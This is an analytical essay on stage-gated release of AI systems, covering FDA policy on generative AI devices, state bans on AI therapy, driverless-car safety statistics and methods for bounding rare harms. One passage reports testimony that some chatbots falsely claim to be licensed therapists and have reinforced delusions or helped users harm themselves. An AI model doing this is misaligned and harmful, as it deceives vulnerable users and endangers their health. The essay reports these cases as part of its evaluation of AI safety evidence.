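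None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA paper also leaves open how much evidence each level of risk would require, which a stage gate has to specify.

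### State bans on AI therapy

Illinois has taken the most restrictive position. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. A Nevada law passed the same year bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

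The argument for a ban is strongest where patients can't judge what they're getting. Researchers told the FDA's committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and that some have reinforced delusions or helped users harm themselves. A state can enforce a ban without evaluating every product.

However, the Illinois law has no stage gate, so no matter how good a chatbot's trial results were, it could not treat anyone there on its own unless the legislature changed the law. The law also covers only products offered as therapy, so people in Illinois can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot. If the ban keeps out a carefully tested product and someone uses an untested one instead, it has probably made that person less safe.

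### The case against waiting

The best-known argument for early release comes from driving. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared releasing driverless cars to the public once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

Kalra and Groves calculated road deaths under each rule in hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. In the short term, the 10% rule saved more lives in nearly all of these futures. In the long term, it did so in all of them. The difference was often hundreds of thousands of lives and sometimes more than half a million.

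A much simpler calculation shows where numbers like these come from. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving. Driverless cars do 5% of the driving in their first five years on the market, 20% in the next five and 50% in the five after that. Under early release, they are 10% safer than people at first, then 50% safer and finally 75% safer. Under the strict rule, the cars go on sale only after ten years of private testing, which developers need to reach 75%.

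| Lives saved | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release, cars improve as planned | 1,000 | 20,000 | 75,000 | 96,000 |
| Early release, cars start 10% *worse* than people, then improve as planned | −1,000 | 20,000 | 75,000 | 94,000 |
| Early release, cars stay 10% worse and nobody notices | −1,000 | −4,000 | −10,000 | −15,000 |
| Wait until cars are 75% safer | 0 | 0 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

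Early release is clearly better in the first row. The benefit comes from getting better cars onto more roads sooner, and hardly any of it comes in the first five years. The second row is therefore nearly as good, even though the cars initially kill more people than human drivers would. The third row starts the same way but ends in disaster because nobody corrects the fault. The case for early release thus depends much less on how safe the cars are at release than on what happens afterwards.

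It also leaves out the risk of a political backlash. If a few terrible crashes in the first years led to a ban, early release could delay the later benefits instead of bringing them forward. The 10% rule is hard to apply too, because chance can easily produce a 10% difference in crash rates. A developer would need far more data to demonstrate a 10% difference than a 75% one.

### Patients who have no doctor

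People also make this argument about health care. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, told the FDA's committee not to expect perfection from chatbots, since driverless cars are judged against human drivers. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, told the same meeting that digital tools help most when people are getting no other care. In its briefing paper, the FDA estimates that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and acknowledges that many do not get consistent treatment. Utah defended its prescription pilots on similar grounds.

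The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is also worried about delay. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could keep useful tools from patients.

The comparison with driving is imperfect because using a chatbot can change whether a patient looks for other care at all, while someone who takes a driverless car can still use a human driver for the next trip. Brooke Trainum, who also spoke at the meeting, warned that chatbots can divert people from proven treatments. Someone who would have found a therapist after three months may settle for a chatbot that helps a little. Committee members also worried that poorer patients would get chatbots while everyone else got human care.

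The FDA is already trying a limited form of early use. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a pilot in which a company can offer a device to certain Medicare patients before the FDA has authorised it. The device must support clinician-supervised care, must not pose a potential for serious risk, and must treat a listed condition, such as depression or anxiety. The company collects data on how patients do, reports harms at intervals such as every six months, and eventually applies for authorisation. The FDA plans to accept about ten companies in each of four areas of care.

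These limits are sensible, and they make TEMPO much more cautious than letting companies sell first and study later. It is harder to defend the provision that lets a company ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. Patients ought to know when they are helping to test an unauthorised device, and telling them would take very little effort.

In July, the FDA (2026) announced the pilot's first participant, Dexcom, which has a program for people with or at risk of diabetes. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that by September the pilot also included the mental health companies Limbic and SonderMind. It quotes critics who object that the companies largely define their own safety limits.

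### Better than whom?

UK law sets a stricter standard for driverless cars than Kalra and Groves do. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Average driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving, falls below that standard. If careful drivers crash 40% less often than average, a car that is 10% safer than average would meet Kalra and Groves's rule but not the British one, because it would still crash one and a half times as often as careful drivers.

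The choice matters a great deal for a newcomer but less for Waymo, whose 82% reduction in injury crashes would beat both standards on that assumption.

The average driver is roughly the right comparator for predicting how many people will die, provided that driverless cars replace all kinds of drivers equally. Robotaxis may not, since some passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but many would have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. The careful driver is a better comparator for what a pedestrian may fairly demand, because someone hit by a car that made an obvious mistake won't be consoled that drunk drivers are worse. The Act is meant to address both concerns, since its principles must also be designed to make Britain's roads safer overall.

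Medicine has a wider range of comparators. The FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice", as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. A panel that can take its time over each case is close to an ideal doctor, while the median clinician may have eleven minutes per patient and a full waiting room. The paper also raises the choice between generalists and specialists, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), and whether to test the device alone or together with a clinician. None of these options compares using the device with seeing no clinician at all.

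In an invented example, 8 of every 10,000 patients who renew a prescription through an AI system come to serious harm within a year, either from the drug or from a problem that a doctor would have caught. The table compares this with three alternatives.

| What the patient would otherwise get | Serious harms per 10,000 patients | Does the AI system pass at 8? |
|---|---|---|
| A careful doctor who reassesses the patient | 3 | No |
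| A hurried doctor clearing a queue of requests | 12 | Yes |
| No renewal, so the patient runs out | 40 | Yes |

The system's record is the same in every row, so people thinking of different rows can disagree about it even if their arithmetic is correct.

Resolving this requires finding out what care the system's users would otherwise have received. Suppose that, of 10,000 users, 30% would have seen the careful doctor, 50% the hurried one, and 20% nobody. The system would reduce their expected serious harms from about 15 to 8. But the 3,000 who would have seen the careful doctor are worse off, with 2.4 expected harms instead of 0.9.

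Suppose the system becomes popular with people who already have good doctors. If the mix of other users stays the same, the system does more harm than good once about 71% of its users would otherwise have had careful care, even if the software doesn't change. A regulator could watch for this by asking users what they would have done without the system, although their answers would be only a rough guide. It could also limit early use to patients who have no regular doctor. These steps seem more useful than arguing about which comparator is correct in general.

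Both sides also tend to overlook that many people already ask general-purpose chatbots for medical or emotional help. For these users, the alternative to a therapy chatbot may be one of those chatbots, most of which no medical regulator has reviewed for such use.

### What trials miss and what early use needs

A trial is good at measuring common effects and poor at finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, a trial with 300 people using it has about a 74% chance of seeing no such case. A trial also tests one version of the software, which the company may replace before the results come out. Innolitics calls this a "snapshot" and wants the FDA to accept less evidence before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. The FDA has asked for views on exactly that trade, and patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments on the paper, according to Reuter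 (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Innolitics has a commercial interest in that trade, but the point about rare harms is right. However, if depressed patients improve by 5 points after two months with an app, monitoring alone can't show how much they would have improved without it. In the example at the start of this section, patients using a sham app also improved by 5 points, so an app that has no effect could still produce years of encouraging data.

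Early use is worthwhile only if the system improves and people notice its harms. Improvement isn't guaranteed. Waymo's injury reduction has stayed at 82% since March. If its cars had been 90% safer than human drivers over the 100 million or so miles added to its data since then, the overall reduction would have risen to about 85%. The cars may have improved a little, or improved while moving onto harder streets, but there is no sign of the steep gains in the RAND argument. This may be because other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes.

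In health care, an AI system may not learn from its patients at all. Jacobson told the committee that the Therabot team never used trial conversations to train the model. Later versions of such products may improve mainly because the general-purpose models underneath them do, which would happen whether or not patients had used the early version. Early release would then give people access sooner, which could still be very valuable, but it wouldn't make the safer product arrive any sooner. The first row of the RAND-style table would then be much less impressive.

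Harm is also harder to notice in care than on the road, since a patient who gets worse may simply stop opening the app.

Arean described to the committee a trial design that would give supporters of both views much of what they want. In a "stepped-wedge" trial, everyone gets the new service, but at different times. Suppose 20 clinics with long waiting lists want a therapy chatbot, and the company can set it up in only five clinics a month. A lottery decides the order. Every clinic has the chatbot by the fourth month, and until then the clinics still waiting serve as the control group. Their patients get the same poor service they would have had anyway, so the trial compares the chatbot with the care it would replace. Clinicians could review the conversations at first, and a second lottery could later decide which clinics reduce that review. Twenty clinics would still be too few to reveal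 the rarest harms.

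## How much exposure it takes to bound a rare harm

Rare harms may not show up in a trial, a pilot or a small fleet's first year. A company that has recorded no harms can estimate an upper limit on the risk, which falls as the number of cases without harm grows, but it can't conclude that its system is harmless.

### The rule of three

Suppose each prescription renewal has the same probability *p* of causing serious harm, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. The probability that *n* renewals in a row cause no serious harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

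(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

For 250 clean renewals, the rule gives 1.2% and the exact equation gives 1.19%. The rule is less accurate for very small samples. With 10 cases, it gives 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%.

If the true risk were above 1.2%, a clean run of 250 renewals would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 1.2%, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe about the risk before the first renewal.

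A regulator can also use the rule in reverse to work out how many cases a stage needs. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an incident.

### When a few incidents have occurred

Most services that run for long enough will have an incident. The Poisson distribution, which also gave the interval for Waymo's serious crashes, extends the rule of three to services that have had incidents. If a system would cause an average of μ incidents over the exposure in question, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which is 5% when μ is 3, as in the rule of three. The chance of seeing one or none is e^(−μ) × (1 + μ), which is 5% when μ is 4.74.

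| Incidents seen | Upper bound on μ | Upper bound on risk after 1,250 cases | Cases needed to show a risk below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.24% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.38% | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.50% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.62% | 7,750 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 0.84% | 10,510 |

The 95% interval for Waymo's crashes had an upper limit of 8.77 for three incidents. This is higher than a one-sided 95% upper bound because the interval splits the 5% chance of error equally between its two ends, while the bound puts all of it at the upper end.

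One incident raises the exposure needed for the same claim by 58%, but the company should fix the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the bound looks good enough, an unsafe system gets several chances to pass, and the probability that it passes rises above 5%.

### What a clean record leaves open

The next table applies the rule to four records. The first is the best-known example in driving and comes from RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they match the death rate of American drivers. The second comes from a study of AMIE, Google's conversational medical AI, in which supervisors oversaw 100 consultations and stopped none for safety reasons. The last two use the sizes of Utah's first two phases and assume that no patient is seriously harmed.

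| Clean record | 95% upper bound | What it fails to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 275 million miles without a death | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Cars that kill as often as the average American driver did in 2013 |
| 100 supervised consultations without a safety stop | 3% | A system that a supervisor would have to stop once in every 40 consultations |
| 250 renewals without serious harm | 1.2% | Serious harm in 1 renewal out of 100 |
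| 1,250 renewals without serious harm | 0.24% | Serious harm in 1 renewal out of 500, or 200 in 100,000 |

Small pilots are good at detecting very dangerous systems. If a system seriously harmed 1 patient in 100, it would have a 92% chance of harming at least one in 250 renewals. If it harmed 1 in 10,000, it would have a 12% chance of harming anyone in 1,250 renewals, so seeing no serious harm would be almost no evidence against a risk of that size.

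The 1,250 renewals also mix two levels of supervision. Only the last 1,000 were made without a doctor's prior approval, and on their own they give a bound of 0.3%. For the first 250, it would be more useful to count the approvals that would have caused serious harm if the doctor hadn't stopped them. The number of safety stops in the AMIE study is closer to this measure, because it shows how often the supervisor had to act.

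### RAND's mileage estimates

Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles of driving needed to support three kinds of claim. The years in brackets are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no incidents at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
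| The rate, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last row is so much larger than the first because the developer has to tell two similar rates apart. If *h* is the human death rate and *r* is the cars' true rate, the miles needed are

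n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The number 1.645 limits the chance of declaring an improvement that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers and 0.872 for autonomous cars, the test requires 11.3 billion miles. Leaving out 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but then a developer whose cars really are 20% safer has only an even chance of proving it. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

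They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before selling the cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objected that the driving would take so many years only because the calculation assumes a fleet of 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

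Jones is right about the years. Waymo's data now cover over 270 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first row. The company added about 100 million miles in six months, which would have taken RAND's hypothetical fleet more than four years. But Waymo collected these miles after removing the drivers, so they don't contradict Kalra and Paddock's claim about what developers can show beforehand.

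They also don't show whether the cars kill fewer people. RAND's figure of 275 million is for miles without a death, but Waymo counts three crashes as causing a serious injury or death, and any of them may have been fatal. The upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none were fatal and 2.9 if all three were. Even the lower figure is no better than the national death rate that RAND used.

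A local benchmark could give a clearer answer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated a fatal crash rate for human drivers over Waymo's first 50 million miles. At that rate, people would have had about 6 fatal crashes over the whole distance. Waymo's upper bound would be 3.0 with no fatal crashes, 4.7 with one, 6.3 with two and 7.75 with three. The difference between one crash and two could therefore decide whether the data show fewer fatal crashes than human driving.

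### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Aviation regulators faced a more extreme version of this problem decades ago. American and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of an aircraft type. Engineers translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

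In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that nobody could establish such a figure before an aircraft entered service. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) summarise the reasons in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Engineers couldn't convincingly show that complex software was free of faults, and they couldn't do enough testing to show that any remaining faults would cause catastrophes rarely enough. Strigini (2025), replying to Jones, recalled that flying before certification added almost nothing to people's initial confidence.

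A record without failures is weak evidence that a system will run without failure for a much longer period. If an assessor treats every value of the system's failure rate λ as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is the integral of e^(−2λt) divided by the integral of e^(−λt), or 1/(2t) divided by 1/t, which is one half. For a period *m* times as long as the test, the chance is 1/(m + 1). A thousand hours without a failure would give about a 1% chance of no failures in the next 100,000.

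Western aviation regulators responded by asking whether the developer followed demanding engineering practices, rather than asking for statistical proof about software faults. The UK's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good engineering and also independent checks, including statistical tests. Such tests are feasible because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single system has to be almost perfect.

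Good engineering doesn't guarantee reliable software either. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

Most harms in prescribing or triage are more common than one in a billion, so testing can contribute much more there. A large renewal service could plausibly handle 30,000 cases and show that its risk was below 1 in 10,000, if it could detect the harms. To show that its risk was below 1 in 10 million, it would need 30 million cases.

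### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the record of operation. Anyone deciding whether to remove a safety driver knows more than how many miles the car has driven, and Bayesian inference lets an assessor use that other evidence too. Before testing, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible level of risk. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them as results come in.

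However, a complete prior is hard to justify because it requires a probability for every possible level of risk. The conclusion also depends heavily on the prior when a test produces few or no failures. An assessor who chooses a curve for mathematical convenience may make the conclusion too optimistic without meaning to.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that serious harm occurs in at most 1 renewal in 10,000." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after testing.

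Call the prior confidence θ and the developer's target ε, and suppose the regulator wants to show that the risk is below a less demanding limit *b*. For a clean record, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and all the remaining doubt just above *b*. A system much more dangerous than *b* would probably have caused harm during the test, so doubt about it would fade quickly. Doubt about a system only slightly worse than *b* lasts longest. After *n* cases without harm, the assessor's confidence that the risk is below *b* is at least

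θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose θ is 90%, ε is 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 1 in 1,000. After 830 clean renewals, the first term is 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828 and the second is 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044. The confidence is 0.828/0.872, or 95%. Under the rule of three, the same confidence would require about 3,000 clean renewals.

The next table shows how much the required exposure depends on the starting confidence. In the driving example, the target is a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers, but the claim is only that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

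| Confidence in the target before testing | Clean renewals needed | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 476 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | 273 million |
| 90% | 830 | 69 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the harm is rare enough needs roughly as much evidence as the rule of three requires, while one who starts at 95% needs no testing because they already have the confidence they want. A regulator should therefore examine the starting figure at least as carefully as the test.

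Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to have no dangerous faults. Simulation and tests of simple backup systems that bring a car to a safe stop can add evidence. This approach is reasonable for a mature technology but much harder to apply to an AI system that renews prescriptions, because there are hardly any earlier systems to learn from. A developer could more easily defend high confidence in a narrow safeguard, such as a fixed rule that blocks certain drugs, than in the whole system.

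The method requires many more miles once someone has died. Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing a death rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. With a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely, it takes 1.15 billion. After a death, the required mileage is highest if the assessor had expected the cars to be almost perfect, because the death nearly refutes the optimistic part of the prior.

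The result after a death depends on an assumed lowest possible risk for the cars, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles. If they had chosen 10^12, the same formula would give about 2.2 billion miles. Nobody could check either assumption by driving, so the result is less certain than the mathematics makes it look.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop and colleagues ask how much further a system can operate before the chance of a mishap becomes unacceptable. Under this approach, a company can start the next stage without proving that its system will be safe forever. A small amount of confidence justifies a small amount of operation. If nothing goes wrong, confidence grows and justifies a larger stage. They call this "confidence bootstrapping".

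The simplest version starts from the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, let *s* be the chance that it would have got through its past operation without a mishap. The chance of a mishap in a next stage *k* times as long as all past operation is then

(1 − P) × s × (1 − s^k) / [P + (1 − P) × s]

Nobody knows *s*, so the method uses the value that makes the chance of a mishap largest. A very frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one probably won't appear in the next stage either, so the worst fault is in between. If *P* is 90% and the next stage is five times as long as the past, the worst *s* is about 0.7, which gives a 6% chance of a mishap.

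Suppose doctors have found no dangerous approval in the first 250 renewals, and a regulator wants at least a 95% chance that each new stage will pass without serious harm. By Bishop and colleagues' figures, the next stage can be three times as long as all past operation if *P* is 90%, equally long if *P* is 82%, and a fifth as long if *P* is 50%.

| Confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage | Fifth stage |
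|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 750 renewals | 3,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| 82% | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 72 | 86 |

With high initial confidence, the service can grow quickly. At 50% confidence, it barely grows, and the company would do better to look for other evidence.

Utah's plan to go from 250 renewals to 1,000 makes the second stage four times as long as the first. By this method, that step would require about 91% confidence beforehand that the system had no dangerous fault. The third phase is a bigger problem because it has no upper limit on renewals. When the next stage is vastly longer than everything before it, the method can guarantee hardly more confidence than *P*, so 1,250 clean renewals would add almost nothing. A stage gate should therefore set a maximum number of patients the system may treat before the next review, as well as a minimum it must treat before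 it can advance.

Adding vehicles also shortens the period of operation that a mishap-free record can justify, by more than people may expect. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years without a mishap. With *k* equal to 5, that record would justify another ten years with the same five vehicles. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record justifies only about ten months at the same confidence. Adding three a month for the first year lengthens the shortest period to 15.4 months.

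A complicated AI system almost certainly has some fault, so high confidence that it has no dangerous fault is usually implausible. Bishop and colleagues avoid this problem for early stages by treating a tiny risk as zero. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its cars will have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no mishap in each stage, which makes *k* equal to 3. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The developer can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After these 13 vehicle-months without a mishap, it can run the nine cars for another 4.3 months. Over the first million kilometres, an accident rate at the target would add about 1% to the chance of a mishap, which is small enough to ignore.

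The same test is much stricter in the renewal example. The background risk would have to be below 1 in 75,000 to add no more than 1% over the 750 renewals of the second stage, and below about 1 in 5 million to add no more than 1% over the 48,000 renewals of the fifth. A real prescribing system therefore probably can't reach the large numbers at the right of the table.

*SCSC Talk* (2022), a seminar for safety engineers, argued that bootstrapping on test exposure alone puts other road users at undue risk, and proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead. The objection is right about a developer that uses its first few incident-free miles to justify driving more. Bishop and colleagues' method is less vulnerable because it requires initial confidence from a source other than test exposure, such as a safety case. But if that confidence is unfounded, the formula will allow stages that are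 much too large.

A single mishap disproves the assumption that the system has no dangerous fault and removes all the confidence based on that assumption. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have a serious accident less than once in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, something is probably wrong. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and the company then has to go back to estimating accident rates.

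### When cases aren't independent

All of these calculations treat each mile or patient as a separate test, but in practice failures often cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe several causes in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A car may enter conditions that it handles badly and stay in them for some time, or a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make a second more likely.

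Repeated cases can make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose 250 renewals come from only 100 patients, and whether a renewal causes harm depends entirely on the patient. The company then has 100 independent tests, so its upper bound is 3% instead of 1.2%.

Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence doesn't always make a claim too optimistic, but doubts about it can have strange effects. A perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, while an unbroken run of successes leaves that possibility open. They also find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, even favourable results will eventually reduce it, so longer testing is pointless until there is some other reason to trust the system.

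### When the risk varies

A single bound describes the average risk over the cases a company happened to have. After 1,250 clean renewals, the overall bound is 0.24%, but if only 12 of them were for a particular blood thinner, the bound for that drug is 22%. Similarly, safe driving in summer is poor evidence of safety on ice. *CUBICS* (2026) offers one remedy, a model that estimates the probability of failure separately for each kind of situation.

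Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, where California had called the cars an "imminent hazard." Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it is not evidence that the cars can handle a closed freeway lane. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly cautioned that the data come from urban roads the company had mapped in advance.

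The risk can also change when the company changes the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a redesign after a death could make the earlier data obsolete. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) still count earlier safe operation when a system moves to a new environment, but give it less weight.

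Strigini accepts that the assumption of a constant system in a constant environment is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because it describes the best case. If a company's evidence would be inadequate even if nothing changed, it is certainly inadequate when things do. This is a good reason to use the rule of three to reject exaggerated claims, but it doesn't support using the rule to approve a system.

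### When reports are missing or too coarse

The rule of three also assumes that someone would notice and report every incident. If people report only a fraction *r* of serious harms, the probability of a reported harm is r × p, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(r × n)

After 1,250 renewals with no reported harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.24% if people report every case, 0.48% if they report half and 2.4% if they report a tenth. If the reporting rate *r* is unknown, the absence of reports gives no usable bound. Following up a random sample of patients may therefore be more useful than a much larger number of renewals with no follow-up. Contacting 300 patients and finding no serious harm gives a bound of 1%. Receiving no reports from 1,250 patients who weren't contacted gives a weaker bound, unless they would report at least 24% of harms.

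Even a complete list of failures may lack the details that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether a driverless car needs to brake or take other emergency action. In their hypothetical log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing between the two kinds.

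If the assessor knows that two of the four were missed dangers, the Poisson bound for such misses is 1.3 per 10,000 decisions. Without that detail, the obvious cautious assumption is that all four were missed dangers, which raises the bound to 1.8. Salako and Muhammad find that naive attempts to be cautious with coarse data can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Zhao and colleagues find a related problem in conservative Bayesian inference. The worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the risk is below a limit, is not the worst case for another, such as the average risk, and using the wrong one makes the answer too optimistic.

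The log also needs to record how many decisions involved real danger. If only 200 of the 50,000 did, two misses are 1% of the dangers, with an upper bound of about 3%. Dividing the misses by all 50,000 decisions would make the monitor look far safer than it is when there is danger.

It can be hard to tell whether a decision was wrong. When a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it. Similarly, when a doctor stops a prescription renewal, nobody learns whether the tablets would have hurt the patient.

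## Whether evidence still counts after an update or a move

A company usually collects evidence on one version of a system in one setting. The next stage often involves a newer version, a different city or a different group of patients. Services that use language models change especially often, because the supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year.

### Starting again, carrying over or discounting

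If a regulator made the company start counting again after every change, a service that changes often would never accumulate much evidence. Suppose a renewal service handles 2,000 requests a month and updates its software every three months. Each version would handle only 6,000 requests, so by the rule of three, the company could never show a risk of serious harm below 1 in 2,000, even if no serious harm occurred. The policy would also discourage companies from fixing faults, since every fix would erase their record.

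At the other extreme, the company could carry over all its old evidence. Waymo's published results pool miles from several years of software. They are a fair record of how much harm its cars have done, but pooling can hide a recent decline in safety. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 200 million miles, and an update then triples the rate. After another 10 million miles, the pooled rate would be only 0.73.

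The remaining option is to count old evidence at a discount, which the company has to justify.

### Using winter driving as evidence about summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate such a discount with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable starting beliefs that fit what an assessor can defend. In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter, and the company wants to make a claim about the same car in the same city in summer. They measure exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road.

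Before any driving, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. The company wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The crucial assumption is that the chance of failure per scenario is no higher in summer than in winter. The assessor is 90% confident of this because adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter.

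After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and with no winter evidence, the assessor's confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, so each winter scenario counts for about an eighth of a summer one. The confidence figures may be a little high, because with no winter evidence the formula for a single setting should apply, and on the same assumptions it gives 82.7% rather than 84.4%.

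Winter evidence also stops helping beyond a certain point. It can make the assessor more confident that the car has no fault that would appear in both seasons. But a car with a fault that appears only in summer could also have a perfect winter record, so only summer driving can remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is harder.

The assumption would be false if summer had hazards that the weather statistics leave out. Suppose the car fails in 100 of every million adverse scenarios and 1 of every million others. Its overall failure rate is then about 15 per million in winter and 10 in summer. If summer also brings more cyclists, and the failure rate in good weather rises from 1 to 7 per million, summer's overall rate is slightly above 15, which is worse than winter's despite fewer adverse scenarios. The comparison is especially risky for driverless cars because they can fail in situations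 that people find easy, such as waiting behind a stopped school bus.

The framework covers only changes of setting, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Updates are probably harder to handle, because software has no equivalent of the weather statistics that can show a new setting is no worse than the old one.

### What a small doubt costs

Zhao and colleagues had already applied similar mathematics to new cities and new versions. In their example, an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. That is enough for 95% confidence that it kills no more often than human drivers, if there was already strong confidence in its engineering. The table shows how many miles without a death a new version would need to support the same claim. The 95% row is calculated with their formula, and the other rows are figures they published.

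| Initial confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 95% confidence, the new version surprisingly needs slightly more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had direct grounds for trusting the old version's engineering but trusts the new version only by comparison. A company may therefore gain more by repeating its engineering checks on the new version than by citing the old version's mileage.

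In the 80% case, adding miles to the old version's record eventually increases the number of miles the new version needs, because a new version can more easily be worse than an old one that was almost perfect. This partly reflects the method's pessimism, but it is a good reason to reconsider the initial confidence as the old record grows.

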